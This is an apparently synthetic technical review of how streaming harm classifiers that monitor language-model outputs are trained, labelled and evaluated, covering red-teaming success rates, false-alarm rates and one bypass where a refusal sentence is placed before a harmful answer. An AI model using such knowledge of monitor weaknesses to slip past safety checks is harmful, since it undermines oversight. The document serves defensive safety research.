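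Even with matching examples, some researchers reject the resulting score. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a follow-up from January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues consider two responses that share a harmless opening, only one of which turns harmful. The standard loss pushes the score to 0.5 throughout the opening. They consider this an error because the opening is harmless, so they weight the loss of a new classifier to avoid it. A score of 0.5 is a correct forecast for that pair. It is a poor forecast for real traffic if far fewer than half of the responses with that opening turn harmful, but more representative data would fix that without a new loss. The remaining disagreement is over whether the score should forecast harm in the finished response or rate the text so far.

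The follow-up also supports letting the classifier read the prompt, despite the heavier demands on the data, because some harmful responses are unrecognisable without it. Replacing the separate prompt and response classifiers with one that reads both together roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000. Two cases are too few for a precise comparison, however.

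### Results as of early 2025

Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical weapons classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The held-out test used 5,681 jailbreak attempts that targeted ten harmful questions with techniques absent from the training data. The system refused over 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without.

The 95% figure is for the whole system, which consists of a prompt classifier, the output classifier and the model's own refusals. The attempts were also less novel for the output classifier than for the prompt classifier, because the unfamiliar techniques changed the prompts, while the responses could look much like those in the training data. Some of these techniques also made the model answer less competently, and Sharma and colleagues suspect that the odd-looking answers were easier to flag.

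Sharma and colleagues separately compared defences on prompts from their red-teaming contest. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model alone, 2% with a prompt classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the other defences. It might also have stopped many of the attacks those defences caught, but the comparison has no figure for the output classifier alone. Sharma and colleagues also did not train a version with onset labels or forecast targets, so their results show that finished-response labels can support a strong defence, but not that they are better than the alternatives.

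The false-alarm rates are also for the whole system. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The effect was larger for chemistry. Of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, the classifiers blocked 3.4% beyond those that the model itself refused. The false-positive rate was 26% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, compared with 1.5% on easier chemistry questions from another test, MMLU. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness.

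Most of the 23.7% increase in inference cost comes from the prompt classifier. In the traffic sample used for the estimate, inputs averaged 19,323 tokens and responses 607. Both classifiers use the same base model, and the output classifier reads only about 3% of the tokens, so it accounts for roughly 0.7 of the 23.7 percentage points.

The red-teaming contest tested an earlier prototype, the one that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying to get answers to ten dangerous questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine reports contained more than six. No report contained more than five answers with the full detail of an unguarded model. These results are also for both classifiers together, and a system that refuses so much traffic is much easier to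 defend than one fit for everyday use. By January 2026, a redesigned system was flagging 0.05% of traffic in a trial on live conversations, but its training no longer gave every prefix equal weight.

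## How loss weights and training schedules change early decisions

A developer can keep one label per response without letting every prefix count equally. Each prefix's term in the loss gets its own weight $a_t$:

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\big[-y\log q_t-(1-y)\log(1-q_t)\big]$$

The plain loss sets every weight to 1. In the pesticide answer, over 99% of that loss came from the four harmless sentences at the start, so training mostly raised their scores. Smaller weights on those sentences would let the classifier keep scores low until sentence 5. It would raise fewer false alarms on harmless answers with the same opening, but give less early warning of harmful ones.

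### Training on the highest score so far

Once a classifier stops a response at sentence 3, it doesn't matter how low it would have scored sentence 4. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained their output classifier on the running maximum of its scores, $m_t=\max_{\tau\le t}q_\tau$, instead of $q_t$.

Suppose a five-token response gets the scores 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Its running maximum is 0.1 at the first token and 0.6 at the other four.

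| | Loss on the scores | Loss on the running maximum |
|---|---:|---:|
| Response is harmless | 1.34 | 3.77 |
| Response is harmful | 9.72 | 4.35 |

If the response is harmless, the spike at token 2 counts four times, because it carries over to every later position. An earlier spike counts more times, just as an earlier false alarm cuts off more of the user's answer. If the response is harmful, the low scores after token 2 don't matter, because the classifier only needs to flag the response once.

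The running maximum still penalizes low scores on the harmless opening of a harmful response. Token 1 adds 2.30 to the harmful response's loss with or without it. In the pesticide answer the scores never fall, so the running maximum always equals the current score and the two losses are identical. If a harmful response has an early peak, the running maximum makes training push that peak up more strongly. The method discourages stray spikes in harmless responses, but it does not train the classifier to keep its scores low until harmful content appears.

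It also makes training harder. Each position's term corrects only the token that produced the maximum, and a token that scored almost as high gets no correction from it. Sharma and colleagues found that this could make training unstable, so they blended the two scores:

$$s_t=(1-\omega)\,q_t+\omega\max_{\tau\le t}q_\tau$$

The weight $\omega$ rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, after which the loss uses only the running maximum. In a run of 10,000 steps, $\omega$ would be 0.5 at step 3,750 and reach 1 at step 7,500. At first, the loss corrects each token's score separately, and it comes to resemble real streaming only once the scores are reasonable.

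### Averaging neighbouring tokens

The January 2026 follow-up by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues uses a linear probe, a single linear layer applied to the hidden states of the model writing the response. Each training label covers the entire prompt and response together.

An earlier probe from Anthropic shows the problem with spreading such a label evenly across tokens. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained a linear probe on the average hidden state of each text. A linear layer's output for an average is the average of its outputs, so the label corrected the probe's output on every token by the same amount. When the researchers also scored new texts by their average hidden state, a short dangerous passage in a long text had little effect on the score, and the probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they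 tried. They then used an identically trained probe to score every token, smoothed the scores with a moving average and took the highest value. This probe's performance fell between those of classifiers that used about 2% and 9% as much computation as the main model. The experiments covered only prompts, but averaging would also dilute the effect of one harmful paragraph in a long response.

The 2026 probe averages over a short window during training as well. Let $z_t$ be the logit at token $t$, the number that $\sigma$ turns into a score. The smoothed logit is

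$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}z_{t-k}$$

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the window length $M$ to 16 tokens. The loss skips the first 15 positions, which lack a full window. Those positions will usually fall in the prompt, because the count starts at the beginning of the exchange. An exchange shorter than 16 tokens gets one score, computed from all its tokens.

If 15 tokens have a logit of −3 and one has a logit of 5, that token's own score is 0.99, but the smoothed score is 0.08. An isolated spike therefore does not stop the stream. Smoothing also delays detection when harm really begins. If the logits jump from −3 to 5 and stay there, the smoothed score passes 0.5 at the seventh harmful token and 0.9 at the eleventh. In use, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and stores only one number. Its delay depends on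 how quickly the weight on old scores decays.

### Putting the weight where the score is already high

The second change sets the weights from the probe's own smoothed logits:

$$a_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

This is a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The constant $\tau$, here a temperature, controls how concentrated the weights are. A very small $\tau$ puts almost all the weight on the highest score, and a very large one makes the weights nearly equal. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use $\tau = 1$.

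The invented example below has five tokens whose logits are already smoothed.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Smoothed logit | −3 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Score | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Weight | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.258 | 0.701 |
| Weighted loss if harmful | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.033 | 0.034 |
| Weighted loss if harmless | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.548 | 2.137 |

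With equal weights, the average loss would be 1.21 whether the response was harmful or harmless. For a harmful response, tokens 1 and 2 would account for 86% of that loss. With softmax weights, the loss is 0.11 if the response is harmful and 2.71 if it is harmless. Softmax weights therefore barely penalize low scores at the start of a harmful response, but they penalize a confident alarm in a harmless response more than twice as heavily as equal weights do. Weighting by the absolute value of the logit would not work, because token 1 would then count as heavily as token 5.

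Early in training, when the logits are still close together, the weights are nearly equal, so all tokens contribute. The weights become selective only as the probe starts to separate harmful from harmless text.

This loss also changes what the score means. Suppose ten responses share an opening and nine of them turn harmful. Each response has two scored positions, the shared opening and the ending, and the probe scores the harmful endings 0.95 and the harmless one 0.05.

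| Score on the shared opening | Total loss, equal weights | Total loss, softmax weights |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 13.99 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 3.71 | 1.37 |
| 0.90 | 1.87 | 2.89 |

Suppose nine of ten responses that share an opening end in harm. Equal loss weights favour a score of 0.90 for that opening, which matches the true share of harmful endings. Softmax weights favour the lowest score, which encourages the probe to hold back a high score until the text distinguishes the harmful responses from the harmless one. This suits a provider that mainly fears false alarms, but the provider loses an early warning that equal weights would have given.

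The loss rewards waiting only if the probe can recognise the later text as harmful. If it cannot, the weights on the harmful endings shrink and the opening counts for more again. The loss also allows the high score to appear away from the harm, at any position that separates harmful exchanges from harmless ones, including one in the prompt.

### What the ablations measure

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested these choices in ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method at a time. The test set had about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to attack the system, and no classifier had been trained on any exchanges from these people. They set each probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so a probe could not do better simply by flagging more.

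The probe with neither smoothing nor softmax weights let through the most attacks. Adding either one helped, and adding both worked best. With both, and with hidden states from every layer, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse, as did probes trained on the running maximum, with or without the gradual blend. This comparison does not show whether Sharma and colleagues should have trained their classifier differently. They fine-tuned a whole language model instead of a linear layer, and their blend reached the pure maximum three-quarters of the way through training, while the probe's blend took the whole run.

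The ablations show that the new loss catches more attacks for the same number of refusals. They do not show whether it catches them earlier or later, because an attack counted as stopped if the probe flagged the exchange at any point, even after the last dangerous sentence. The delay that the arithmetic predicts is therefore still untested.

### The production system

The finished system runs the probe on every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also checks the exchange, and the system combines the two logits with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The system ran for a month on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025, in a shadow deployment, which means it recorded verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%.

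Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare it with three other systems. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computation (first system = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
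| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The advertised 40-fold saving in compute is relative to the second system, which uses the most compute of the four. Relative to the first, the saving is about 29-fold. Before the probe was added, moving to two stages, with newer models and more efficient serving, had already cut the second system's compute by a factor of 5.4. The probe system cut it by a further factor of eight.

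The refusal rate is well below the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but two of the intermediate systems refused even less. The gain in robustness is also uncertain, because testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts and would have found 1.7 on average at the third system's rate. The probe's clearest contribution is that it needs little compute, because it reuses hidden states. The softmax loss's benefit in production is unknown, because every version of the full system used it.

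### Fixing the two ends of a response

*Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) chooses the prefixes it trains on by their position. Its detector is a 20-million-parameter network attached to an intermediate layer of the generating model. The network keeps a running memory of the response, and learned gates control how much of that memory is overwritten at each token.

With only the finished-response label $y$ available, the main part of the loss uses the first $N$ tokens and the last $N$. Writing $\mathrm{ce}(q_t, y)$ for the cross-entropy between a score and a label, it is

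$$L_{\text{anchor}}=\frac{1}{2N}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathrm{ce}(q_t,0)+\sum_{t=T-N+1}^{T}\mathrm{ce}(q_t,y)\right]$$

The first sum labels every opening harmless, whatever the response becomes. The second applies the response's own label to the end. Li, Wu and colleagues add two penalties, which apply along the whole response:

$$L=L_{\text{anchor}}+\lambda_{1}\,\mathrm{mean}\,|z_{t+1}-z_t|+\lambda_{2}\,\mathrm{mean}\,\max(0,\,z_t-z_{t+1})$$

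The first penalty discourages the logit from moving up and down, and the second discourages it from falling. (The paper's printed formula for the second has the opposite sign and would penalise rises, but its text describes a penalty on falls.)

The default for $N$ is 10. If the pesticide answer has 160 tokens, the loss labels tokens 1 to 10 harmless and tokens 151 to 160 harmful, and leaves the 140 between them unlabelled. The penalties do not determine where in that stretch the score should rise, because a logit that climbs from −3 to 3 without falling changes by 6 in total, whether it climbs at token 20 or token 140. The timing therefore has to depend on the information the network extracts from the hidden states.

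The ablation tested the loss and the memory separately, on two text benchmarks and two that combine images with text. The figures are streaming F1, which counts a response as flagged if any of its tokens is flagged.

| Network and loss | WildGuard | S-Eval | MMSafetyBench | FigStep |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No memory, label on last token only | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| No memory, Kelp's loss | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
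| Memory, label on last token only | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Memory, Kelp's loss | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The effect of the loss is clearest on WildGuard. The network with memory, trained only on the last token, has an F1 of 0.84 when only its last score counts, but 0.51 when any token can trigger a stop. Letting any token trigger a stop can only add flags, so the drop must come from false alarms partway through harmless responses. With Kelp's loss, the same network has F1s of 0.85 and 0.83 respectively, so its intermediate scores are nearly as reliable as its last one.

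The benefit is uneven, though. On S-Eval, the loss adds only two points to the network with memory. On WildGuard, it makes the network without memory worse, perhaps because that network is less able to recognise when a response has changed direction. The image results are also weaker than they look, because flagging every response already scores well. In MMSafetyBench, 110 of the 200 test responses are harmful, so flagging everything would score 0.71, exactly what the simplest detector scores. The same is true of FigStep, where flagging everything scores 0.75. Kelp beats that rule by nine points on MMSafetyBench and six on FigStep.

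Li, Wu and colleagues also compared Kelp with the monitor in *From Judgment to Interference*, which was trained with a label for every token. On that monitor's own dataset, Kelp stopped at the first flagged token and reached a macro F1 of 97.57, against 97.45 for the monitor. Kelp was trained only with response labels, which suggests that token labels may not be necessary. But the two detectors also differ in their networks and stopping rules, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels. Llama Guard 3, a much larger model with 8 billion parameters, did better than Kelp after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, reaching 0.89 on WildGuard's streaming measure against Kelp's 0.83.

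### When the harm comes first

Kelp's loss assumes that responses start harmlessly. To check this, Li, Wu and colleagues had a language model find the first harmful word in each response. That word fell within the first ten tokens in only 1.25% of cases. But in Lenin and colleagues' first training corpus, 97.8% of unsafe responses (141,599 of 144,721) are harmful from the first token.

Part of the gap probably comes from what each team counted. Lenin and colleagues marked the start of the passage that makes the response unsafe, which can come well before any word that is harmful in itself. Some of their responses also came from models with reduced safety training, which tend to start answering immediately, whereas Li, Wu and colleagues used widely deployed models that often begin with a disclaimer.

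On a corpus like the one Lenin and colleagues built, Kelp's loss would label the opening of almost every harmful response as harmless. This might delay the stop by only ten tokens or so in a long response, but it is a bigger problem in short ones. In a harmful response of 15 tokens, tokens 6 to 10 are among both the first ten and the last ten, so the loss as written labels them both harmless and harmful, which pushes their scores toward 0.5. In a harmful response of ten tokens, every token gets both labels. A slur or a one-line answer could pass unflagged, and the miss would barely change average F1 if the test set had few such responses.

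A smaller $N$ reduces the risk. On S-Eval, F1 rose as $N$ increased from 1 to 6, then fell once $N$ became too large. Li, Wu and colleagues suggest that an overly strong assumption suppresses useful spikes and spreads labelling errors over more tokens.

### The order in which prefixes appear

Curriculum training orders the examples, usually from easy to hard. A developer could start with short prefixes and lengthen them, or start with whole responses and shorten them. A related method, random truncation, cuts each response at a random point, so the prefix lengths follow no particular order during training.

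Random truncation turns out to be close to the plain loss. If a developer cuts a response of $T$ tokens at a uniformly random point $K$ and trains only on the score there, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_K]=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss at prefix $t$. This is the plain loss averaged over the response, so long responses no longer count for more than short ones. Where one pass already scores every prefix, truncation otherwise adds only noise. It's more useful for classifiers of the BERT family, which can't do that.

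Yu and colleagues use a fixed sampling recipe instead. Each safe response supplies one early prefix and the full text. Each unsafe response supplies up to two prefixes from before the harm begins, several from just after it, and the full text. For the pesticide answer, these might end at sentences 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. This concentrates training on the point where the verdict changes, but it requires knowing where that point is, which a single label per response doesn't provide. By contrast, Wang and colleagues trained ForeSight only on the first token's hidden states, so it doesn't assess the rest of the response.

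A curriculum can be written as weights $a_t$ that change during training. Unlike the softmax and Kelp losses, a curriculum that ends with a long enough stage on all prefixes equally has the plain loss as its final goal, so the best scores are still the true shares of harmful endings. The order would then make no difference for a linear probe, because the plain loss has no local minimum where training could get stuck. For a larger network, the order could affect how quickly it learns and how much it memorises. Starting with whole responses seems more promising than starting with short prefixes, whose text explains their labels least. Whole responses have the most reliable labels, and the network could learn to recognise harm before it trains on prefixes that contain none.

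A limited search found no controlled comparison of short-to-long, long-to-short and random training orders for harm classifiers. The schedule for $\omega$ changes only the loss and uses every prefix from the first step, so it does not test order. The second training phase that Lenin and colleagues use adds new responses, so it does not test order either. The closest case in text is the version of ShieldHead that Li, Wu and colleagues trained to compare with Kelp. They turned off its token-level supervision for the first half of training but did not vary the schedule, so the results do not show whether the delay helped.

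Any comparison would also need a baseline classifier trained only on finished responses, which may be hard to beat by much. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, such classifiers reached most of their full-response performance after reading 30% of a response, so a curriculum could improve performance most before that point.

Image generation offers a closer parallel to the long-to-short order. A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise in steps, so a detector can check the picture before it is finished. In *FlowGuard*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) give every intermediate picture the final image's label. They train the detector first on clean images or late steps, then gradually add earlier, noisier ones. They argue that a detector trained on very noisy pictures from the start may learn accidental patterns in the noise. FlowGuard's F1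 was more than 30% above that of existing methods, but this is the combined effect of the training order, a faster way of reconstructing the pictures and a filter that removes noise.

The method may not carry over to text. A half-finished picture often contains a blurred version of the final one, which a detector can learn to recognise. The first sentence of the pesticide answer gives no comparable preview of sentence 5, which the model may never write. FlowGuard's loss also penalises a detector for changing its score between steps of the same image. On text, that penalty would discourage a classifier from changing its score when the response turns harmful.

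## The view that a prefix is harmful only once harm has appeared

Onset labels mark where a response turns harmful, which the classifier has to infer when trained with the losses in the previous section. A prefix gets the label 1 only if it already contains harmful text, so the first four sentences of the pesticide answer count as harmless whatever the model writes next.

### The label rule

Lenin and colleagues define the onset as the first character of the earliest passage that makes a response unsafe under their written policy. If that character falls in token $o$, the prefix that ends at token $t$ gets the label

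$$y_t=\begin{cases}0 & t<o\\ 1 & t\ge o\end{cases}$$

A harmless response has no onset, so all its prefixes get the label 0. Suppose the pesticide answer has 160 tokens, 20 in each sentence. Its onset is token 81, so the first 80 prefixes get 0 and the last 80 get 1.

The label stays at 1 even if the response returns to harmless material, because the harmful passage is still part of the prefix. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer about carbon monoxide poisoning that first becomes harmful in its second sentence. The fourth sentence gives ordinary advice about ventilation, but a prefix that ends with it is still harmful.

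The rule is attractive partly because the label depends only on the prompt and the text so far, whereas no classifier can predict with certainty how an unfinished response will end. The best score for a prefix also doesn't depend on which model is writing or on how many training responses turn harmful. In the earlier example of 50 responses to the pesticide question, every response that opened with "The" later turned harmful, so finished-response labels gave that opening a best score of 1. Onset labels give it 0 because no harm has appeared yet.

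The classifier is therefore no longer penalized for giving harmless lead-ins low scores. With the scores used earlier for the eight sentences (0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.50, 0.95 and then 1), finished-response labels gave a loss of 7.25, nearly all of it from the harmless sentences. Onset labels give a loss of 1.12. Of that, 0.69 comes from the score of 0.50 on sentence 4, and training lowers that score.

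A provider can also justify a stop more easily, because a classifier that has learned its labels well stops just after the harmful passage, and a user or an auditor can read that passage. If a classifier stops at sentence 2 because similar openings often lead to harmful text, there is no such passage to read, and the rest of the answer might have been harmless.

### Refusals that turn into answers

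Some responses decline the request and then fulfil it. Lenin and colleagues sort their training responses into those that comply, those that refuse and those that do some of each. The mixed group makes up 7% of their first corpus, or 33,431 responses. If a response says that it cannot help and then explains how the requested act is generally done, the harm begins at the start of the explanation.

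The refusal sentence gets 0 whether the response goes on refusing or later turns harmful. Labels based on the finished response would give the same sentence 1 when the response turns harmful and 0 when it doesn't, so a classifier trained on them would score refusals as slightly dangerous.

Lenin and colleagues included responses that refuse and then comply in the training data because an attacker could get a harmful answer past an earlier version of their classifier by putting a single refusal sentence in front of it. These responses train the classifier to raise its score after a safe-looking start.

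### Finding the onset

Someone or something has to locate the onset in each harmful response. Zhao and colleagues do it by sampling, for a streaming classifier called Qwen3Guard-Stream. From each prefix $P_i$, several language models write continuations $R_{i1},\dots,R_{ik}$. A full-response classifier $f$ rates each completed version as safe, controversial or unsafe. A second model $g$, the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, then judges the prefix alone, under instructions not to predict what follows. The onset is the first token that passes both tests:

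$$o=\min\Big\{i:\ \tfrac1k\textstyle\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbb 1\big[f(P_i\oplus R_{ij})\neq\text{safe}\big]\ge 0.85\ \text{ and }\ g(P_i)=\text{unsafe}\Big\}$$

The symbol $\oplus$ joins the prefix to its continuation. Zhao and colleagues chose 85% because it matched human annotations well in pilot experiments. They added the second test because language models sometimes continue harmless text in harmful ways, which would make a harmless token look like the start of the harm.

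For their first corpus, Lenin and colleagues instead asked a judge model to quote the first passage that made the response unsafe. A program then found the quotation in the response and recorded the position of its first character. They excluded a response from training if two judges disagreed about it.

A classifier could learn when harm begins from only a few responses in that corpus, because nearly all the harmful ones are harmful from the first token. For a second corpus, Lenin and colleagues had a model write a harmless opening, such as a caveat, a refusal or an overview, and a harmful continuation separately, then joined them. About half of the 53,282 harmful responses in this corpus (51.2%) have a harmless opening. The position of the join is known exactly, but the continuation may itself begin with a few harmless words. A classifier could also learn to detect harm from an abrupt join,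 a cue that real responses lack.

A simpler method is to judge the response as it grows, one sentence at a time. *SingProbe Technical Report* (Sing Team, Ant Group, 2026) uses this method to build a test set, SingStreamBench. A judge model reads the first sentence, then the first two, and so on until it labels the prefix unsafe. The onset of harm is the start of the last sentence added. The team avoids labelling single tokens because harm often comes from a combination of words, and it found many errors in the word-level labels that Li and colleagues derived from parts of speech.

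An existing streaming classifier can also label where harm begins. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) trained a small add-on to a generating model, using the smallest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream as the teacher. The onset is the first of two consecutive tokens that the teacher flags. The teacher found an onset in 88.4% of the harmful training responses. In the rest, every sampled position before the end is labelled 0, so training discourages the new classifier from flagging harm that the teacher missed.

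These methods differ greatly in cost. The table gives the work for the 160-token pesticide answer, assuming 16 sampled continuations per prefix.

| Method | Work to find the onset | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, then a judge | 2,560 continuations, each rated, plus the judge's checks | Token |
| Quoted passage | 2 judgements | Character |
| Growing prefixes | 5 judgements | Sentence |
| Existing streaming classifier | 1 pass | Token |
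| Onset built into the text | None, but a model must write the response | Character |

Kavumba and colleagues' objection that onset labels are expensive therefore applies mainly to sampling. Missing onset labels are still a problem with existing data in other languages. For a version covering 17 languages, Lenin and colleagues used a public dataset with only one label per response, so they had to treat all 251,791 of its harmful responses as harmful from the first token.

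### How Qwen3Guard-Stream works

Zhao and colleagues had already collected more than 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses for their full-response classifier, 58.8% of them responses. Models with safety training rarely write harmful text, so the team used base models to produce it. They also collected the reasoning that some models write before answering. Several Qwen models voted on the labels, and the voted labels had an F1 above 0.9 against human labels on a validation set. The sampling procedure turned labels for whole responses into labels for tokens.

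The classifier has three labels: safe, unsafe and controversial. The last covers content whose harmfulness depends on context or on a provider's policy. To find such content, Zhao and colleagues trained a strict and a lenient classifier on half the data and applied both to the other half, then swapped the halves. They labelled an example controversial when the two classifiers disagreed. A provider can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

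Qwen3Guard-Stream is a Qwen3 language model with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters and two small classifiers attached to its last layer. One rates the prompt once, at its final token. The other rates the response at every token, giving a probability for each of the three labels and for eight categories of harm, such as violence or self-harm. The training loss averages cross-entropy over all response tokens and includes the category only where the correct label is unsafe or controversial. The system stops a response only after flagging two tokens in a row, so that a single stray score cannot end it.

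On seven English sets of responses, the three sizes of streaming classifier averaged F1 scores of 79.2, 81.8 and 81.1. Full-response classifiers of the same sizes, trained by the same team, averaged 82.0, 83.7 and 83.9, so the streaming versions scored about two to three points lower. All these averages use whichever mode, strict or loose, did better on each test set. A deployed classifier could not choose its mode that way, so its scores would probably be lower.

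Zhao and colleagues also tested when the classifier first flags harm. Annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in 813 responses, and the classifier's first flag fell within that sentence in about 86% of them. Another 569 responses included the model's reasoning, which is longer and less orderly. The classifier detected the harm within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of these.

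The 86% is weak evidence of good timing. Kavumba and colleagues note that the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the 813 responses, so a classifier that flagged every response immediately would have scored about 91%. Since all 813 responses are harmful, none of its flags would have counted as false alarms.

Zibakhsh and colleagues retested the smallest version on the same responses, with thresholds that limited how many safe validation responses it could flag.

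| Limit on flagged safe responses | Harmful responses detected | First flag in the marked sentence | Median delay after onset |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 84.7% | 77.1% | 7 tokens |
| 1% | 61.0% | 43.3% | 17 tokens |

At the stricter limit, the classifier misses nearly two in five harmful responses and takes more than twice as long to flag a typical one it catches. A provider with mostly harmless traffic would probably want a limit of 1% or lower.

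### Extra weight near the onset

Most tokens in a long response are far from the onset and have little to do with timing. Lenin and colleagues therefore give the nearby tokens more weight in the loss:

$$L=\frac{\sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{ce}(p_t,y_t)}{\sum_t w_t},\qquad w_t=\begin{cases}\lambda & |t-o|\le 16\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $p_t$ is the score after token $t$ and $\mathrm{ce}$ is the cross-entropy. The larger weight $\lambda$ applies only to responses that change from harmless to harmful. It is 5 for the first corpus and 3 for the second, where such responses are 23 times as common. Responses that are harmful from the first token, or never harmful, have a weight of 1 throughout.

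In the pesticide answer, the window runs from token 65 to token 97. These 33 tokens are 21% of the response, but they carry 57% of the weight when $\lambda$ is 5 and 44% when it is 3. Training therefore penalises flagging ten tokens before the harm appears as heavily as failing to flag ten tokens after it appears. The score should stay low until sentence 5 and then rise steeply. The size of the benefit is unknown, because Lenin and colleagues do not compare this loss with an unweighted one.

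Even if a classifier learns this perfectly, its score rises only after harmful text appears, so Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer for the most dangerous subjects.

### Whether the labels improve timing

The clearest evidence that labels within a response improve detection during streaming comes from Zibakhsh and colleagues. When they trained their classifier only on the last token of each prompt and response, it detected 19.9% of harmful responses during streaming, with false alarms limited to 5%. Adding labels at 128 points in each response raised this to 83.5%. The F1 on finished responses stayed near 81.5, so a test on finished responses would not have revealed the difference.

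That comparison shows the value of training on prefixes, which is also possible with finished-response labels. A pilot run without the teacher's onset labels gives better evidence of what those labels add. It detected 85.0% of harmful responses at the same limit, slightly more than the final version, but with a median delay of 25 tokens instead of 5. The onset labels apparently made detection faster but not more frequent. The pilot used only one random seed, so the exact difference is uncertain.

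The Sing Team's results suggest that a classifier can learn when harm begins in a response without labels marking that point. The team trained several probes on a generating model's hidden states, using one label per response. Each probe was a small attention block followed by a linear layer. The team measured the chance that a token after the onset of harm scores higher than one from harmless text. Averaged over three test sets, this chance was 0.92 with equal loss weights and 0.95 with the softmax weights from the previous section, compared with 0.90 for the best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream.

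The probes had other advantages, however. They used different training data and another model's hidden states, and the judge that located the onsets in SingStreamBench had also helped to label that training data. On the only one of the three test sets that the Sing Team did not build, its probe and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream both scored 0.955. On the 813 responses that Zhao and colleagues had annotated, Zibakhsh and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream detected more than the Sing Team's probe, 84.7% against 71.8%. Each classifier does best on data from its own makers, so these comparisons cannot show which labels are better.

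### Disagreement about where harm starts

Zhao and colleagues report that annotators often disagree about which token begins the harm, so for their timing test they asked annotators to mark the sentence where it begins and discarded responses with inconsistent answers. Yet the classifier's training labels change at a single token, which people can't reliably identify.

A defender of this view can reply that such disagreements affect only a small part of the response. If one annotator says harm begins at sentence 5 of the pesticide answer and another says sentence 6, their labels differ on 20 of the 160 tokens. The finished-response label differs from the first annotator's labels on 80 tokens and from the second's on 100. If the training data includes both labels for the disputed sentence equally often, the best score for that sentence is 0.5, which is reasonable for text that half of the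 annotators consider harmful.

The extra weight near the onset weakens this reply. If the harm starts at sentence 6 but is labeled as starting at sentence 5, the 20 wrong labels make up 12.5% of the response's labels but carry 30% of the weight with $\lambda=5$. Lenin and colleagues reduce the risk by leaving contested responses out of their first corpus, but then the classifier isn't trained on borderline cases, such as an explanation that is almost detailed enough to follow. Tests that discard ambiguous responses also don't measure how well it handles them.

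### Tokenizers

Kavumba and colleagues also object that onset labels depend on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The same point in the pesticide answer might be token 81 for one model and token 74 for another, so a label stored as a token number would be wrong for the second model.

Storing the onset as a character position largely solves this, because the position can be quickly converted for each new tokenizer. Lenin and colleagues do this, and they label a token harmful if it contains characters from both sides of the onset, so the boundary moves by less than one token. A setting measured in tokens, such as the 16-token window, would still cover a different amount of text with each tokenizer.

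### Forecasting within the labels

Zhao and colleagues use a sampling test that estimates how often continuations of a prefix turn out harmful and checks whether the share is at least 85%. Because this test is a forecast, their onset labels depend less on the text already written than the label rule implies.

The judge's test limits the effect of sampling. Suppose the share passes 85% at token 83, where sentence 5 has only announced a procedure, and the judge first finds harm at token 90. The onset is then token 90, because both tests must pass. Sampling can make the onset later than the judge alone would, but never earlier. Even a delay should be uncommon, because once a prefix contains harmful text, every completed version contains it too. In practice, sampling probably serves mostly as a check on the judge, and the Sing Team's method is close to using the judge alone.

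The judge's verdict may still depend partly on prediction. A half-written instruction can look harmful only because a reader guesses how it will end, and telling a model not to guess may not prevent this. Judging only complete sentences avoids most of the problem, but it locates the start of the harm less precisely.

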